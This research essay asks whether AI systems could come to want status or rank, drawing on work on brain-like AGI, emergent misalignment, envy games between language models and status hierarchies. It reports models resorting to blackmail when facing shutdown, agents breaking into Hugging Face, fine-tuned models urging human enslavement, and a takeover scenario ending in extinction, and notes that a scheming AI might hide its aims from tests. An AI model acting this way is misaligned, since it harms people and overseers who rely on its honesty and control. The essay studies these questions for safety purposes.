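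Byrnes doubts that a desire for status could be innate, because he thinks the idea of status is too abstract for genes to pick out. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, begins with random connections and learns everything it knows. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. When a girl hears from one friend that another friend thinks she is cute, some pattern of activity in her cortex represents this news. But her cortex built that pattern from scratch, so her genes could not have specified it in advance. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He thinks evolution got round it by using simpler signals, such as the sight of a face or the sound of a voice, to trigger rewards, and that people learn to desire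 status, among other things, from those rewards.

If Byrnes is right that the brain has no innate desire for status, nobody could copy one from it into an AI. That would make a brain-like AGI less likely to want rank, but wouldn't rule it out. People come to want status anyway, and an AI that learned from similar rewards could too. Unlike genes, programmers can also compute an AI's position in a league table and reward the AI directly for it, which would take very little code.

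Leaving the nastier human drives out of an AI might also weaken the kinder ones. In an earlier version of his introductory series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes thought it plausible that jealousy and the sense of fairness come from the same innate reactions, so an AI without jealousy might not value fairness or equality between people for their own sake. He has since concluded that programmers could separate the circuit for compassion from the one for schadenfreude, but he still expects side effects. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the concern that our sympathy depends on briefly simulating what another person feels, which an AI lacking a major human emotion might do badly. Byrnes suggests that programmers trying to make an AI kind might therefore have to include a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, unless they can find a way around the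 problem.

An AI would acquire a rank motive in this way only if somebody built a brain-like AGI and copied human social drives well enough to give it ambition but not well enough to restrain it. Byrnes doesn't expect such an AI to come first. In the scenario he assumes, the earliest brain-like AGI is a "ruthless sociopath" that pursues its reward with callous indifference to people, and he thinks this would probably end in human extinction. An ambitious AI might come later, because he also assumes that other groups would catch up within a year or two, or perhaps a few months, and some of them might copy human drives less carefully than he would.

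### Learning about domination from people

A language model could come to resent low status without anyone programming it to, because it learns from text by people, many of whom have resented their bosses, fought for promotion or imagined ruling the world. This weakens an argument Yudkowsky made in 2008, when he mocked the idea that an AI would rebel like a resentful teenager if its makers treated it badly. He asked whether programmers would really write, line by line, the code that made it hate them for giving it low status.

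A model may learn patterns of dominance from human writing without coming to want rank. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that models learn the ways people deal with one another, which they sort into four kinds using the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory: sharing within a group, ranking by authority, keeping things even, and trading at a price. Most everyday writing is cooperative, and training on human ratings makes models more cooperative. They think this makes coercive patterns less prominent but doesn't erase them, so the patterns can return when power is very unequal, the stakes are high and there is no easy way out. In Anthropic's simulated tests, models that faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation sometimes resorted to blackmail. Sornette, Lera and Wu interpret this as something people have often done in that position,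 not as a sign of malice.

Sornette and colleagues don't test their interpretation with experiments of their own. If they are right, a takeover would be a dangerous moment, because the victorious AI would have more power over others than any human has ever had. It might act as absolute rulers do in the books it learned from, whether or not it wanted to rule. Some of what it had learned might also protect people, since in Fiske's account of authority, superiors owe guidance and protection to the subordinates who obey them.

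A 2025 experiment shows how easily a language model can start to talk like a tyrant. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned the relationship between humans and AI. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

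When asked for its philosophical thoughts about humans and AIs, the retrained model sometimes answered that AIs were superior and should enslave humans. But the 20% covers every kind of misaligned answer, including bad advice to users and praise for Nazis, so the model called for enslaving humans less often than that. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes proposed mass slaughter, which would leave it fewer people to rule.

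Training data other than computer code can produce the same result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

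This may mean that the training gave the model a motive, so that it now wants AIs to stand above people. It may instead mean that the training taught the model to play a character, an assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's program, and such a character might well have other unpleasant opinions.

One comparison by Betley and colleagues supports the second interpretation. They trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but this time the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This copy gave almost no misaligned answers. Both copies learned to write insecure code, but only the first learned to do it without telling the user, so the assistant's apparent character seems to have mattered more than the code.

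*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that accompanied the misaligned answers and was also strong when the model read the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report that a model's internal activity before the harmful training can predict, in some detail, how it will score on a question afterwards. This suggests that the training partly draws on tendencies the model already had.

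A model with a settled goal of ruling humanity would presumably pursue it across tasks and try to hide it. Such ideas appeared openly in only some of the retrained models' answers, and a little more training removed the tendency. These experiments are therefore better evidence that the models learned a role than that they wanted rank for its own sake.

An AI that only plays the role of a tyrant can still be dangerous. If it controlled real weapons, it could do much the same harm as an AI that wanted to rule, and further training might reward the role until it became permanent. But a role would protect humans less than a stable desire for subjects would, because the AI could drop it as soon as its circumstances changed. Many of the machines in the stories it learned from are exterminators, so it could play that role instead. In *The Terminator*, which LeCun and Zador use as their example,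 the computer Skynet starts a nuclear war.

### Rivalry between language models

A model's behaviour in games is better evidence of what it wants than its opinions about slavery, because it can show what the model will give up. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested eight language models for envy by letting them divide points between themselves and another model. In one version of the game, a model had these options:

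| Option | Its own points | The other model's points | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A model that cared only about its own points would choose A. One that wanted to be ahead by any margin would choose B, giving up one point to finish in front. One that wanted the biggest possible lead would choose D and finish with a negative score. The paper describes this as a version in which earning more points also widens the lead, but in its numbers a wider lead means fewer points, which makes the choice a better test of envy than the paper suggests.

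To measure the envy, suppose that a model values each option at its own points plus *w* times the other model's points. It prefers B to A when

4 + w > 5 + 7w

which means that *w* is below −1/6. Such a model dislikes each point the other gets at least a sixth as much as it likes a point of its own. To choose D, it would need a *w* below −3/4.

After the model's first choice, the researchers told it whether it was ahead or behind and let it change its choice. They then told it what the other model had supposedly chosen and let it change again. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved to options that badly hurt its opponent, even when they hurt Llama too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B. Grok 3 Mini mostly tried to get as many points as it could. In another version of the game, a Qwen model cooperated at first, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to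 reduce the opponent's score.

Some of the explanations mention rank openly. GPT-5 mini could choose 5 points for itself and 7 for its opponent, or 4 for itself and 2 for its opponent. It chose the second option, explaining that the first would leave it "worse off comparatively". Claude made the same choice but called it a positive-sum outcome in which both models gained, although the other option would have given them 12 points between them instead of 6. Ramamoorthy and colleagues conclude that ethical language can hide a competitive choice. But they also describe a Mistral model as cooperative for reliably choosing this option, because it gave fairness as its reason. How competitive a model looks therefore depends partly on whether we judge it by its choices or its explanations.

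These choices are the closest thing to evidence of a rank motive in the tests, since some models gave up points to get ahead. But the instructions presented the game as an evaluation out of 100 points. A model could reasonably have taken this to mean it was supposed to win, just as a person playing Monopoly tries to bankrupt their friends. The points were also worthless outside the game, so the models gave up nothing of real value.

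Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure envy in people. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed that it was hard to bear another model's greater intelligence, and called the "audacity of a lesser model" infuriating. Yet the models mostly denied being envious when asked directly. The researchers acknowledge that the models may report emotions they don't have. All eight models are from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may behave differently.

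Other researchers have tested how models respond to being given a rank. For a master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, rate how positive a film review was. He introduced one copy as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee", then showed each the other's rating and let it revise its own. The junior moved towards the senior's rating in 59% of trials, and the senior moved towards the junior's in 24%.

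Differences in ability could outweigh the titles. When Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model deferred in 78% of trials whichever title it had. The stronger model deferred in only 37% of trials when it was senior, but in about 75% when it was junior. Barkett warns that AIs that seek status might deceive people or resist correction. But he measured how models act once they have a rank, which can show that they know how hierarchies work but not whether they want to rise in them.

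Models can also become rivals because of a goal in their instructions. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models played creatures that hunted, talked and fought. Some were instructed to care about their own survival and reproduction, though nothing in their instructions told them to attack each other. One of these selfish agents decided that another of its own type was its most dangerous competitor for a "reproductive niche" and attacked it without provocation. It kept attacking even though its victim never hit back, and a group of moral agents eventually killed it. The attacker was trying to eliminate its rival and showed no interest in keeping it alive as an inferior.

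Models do not always compete. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents with the option to cooperate took each other's payoffs into account as well as their own. In the envy game's terms, their *w* was positive. When the agents were in similar positions, they tended to maximise their total payoff. Large differences between them prevented this, which is discouraging because a superintelligence and a human would differ far more than any two agents in the experiment.

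Outside such games, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how an evaluation scored them.

Together, the tests suggest that language models understand rank, act on the ranks people give them, and sometimes give something up to get ahead in a game. None shows that a model wants rank for its own sake, and they provide no basis for estimating how many future AIs will.

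### How to recognise a rank motive

The clearest evidence would be an AI that gave up something it needed in order to stay above others, when its rank brought it no other benefit. Suppose an AI has 100 hours of computer time for its work and could use all of them. Another AI, which it will never meet or compete with, has 110 hours for an unrelated project. Researchers offer to destroy 30 of the other AI's hours if the first AI gives up 10 of its own, which would leave it ahead 90 to 80. In a second trial, the other AI starts with 60 hours, so the same offer would change the totals from 100 and 60 to 90 and 30.

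| What the AI wants | When the other AI has 110 hours | When the other AI has 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| To do its own work | Refuses | Refuses |
| To be ahead by any margin | Accepts | Refuses |
| To be as far ahead as possible | Accepts | Accepts |
| To frustrate the other AI (spite) | Accepts | Accepts |

The table applies to an AI that cares enough about its rank, or about frustrating the other AI, to give up the 10 hours. The first trial alone can't distinguish a rank motive from spite. The second identifies an AI that only wants to be ahead, because such an AI is already ahead and has nothing to gain. To distinguish an AI that wants the widest possible lead from a merely spiteful one, the researchers could offer it extra hours it couldn't use in exchange for a few it could. The first might accept, but the second would not, since the extra hours wouldn't harm the other AI.

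Researchers would also have to rule out more ordinary explanations. An AI might accept because it thought they wanted it to compete, so they should avoid scores, opponents and other signs of a contest. It might expect its lead to be useful later, or think it might still meet the other AI. It might also be playing a role, in which case its choices should change when it is given a different one. An AI that kept giving something up to stay ahead across many tasks and roles would be much stronger evidence than anything in the envy game.

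A refusal would be harder to interpret. Developers train models not to appear power-hungry, and a capable AI that planned to rule the world might recognise the test and turn down a few hours of computer time to hide its plan.

The envy game compared models only with other models, and an AI that accepted a loss to outrank another model might not care about outranking people. Researchers could check this by repeating the offer with a team of human scientists in place of the second AI.
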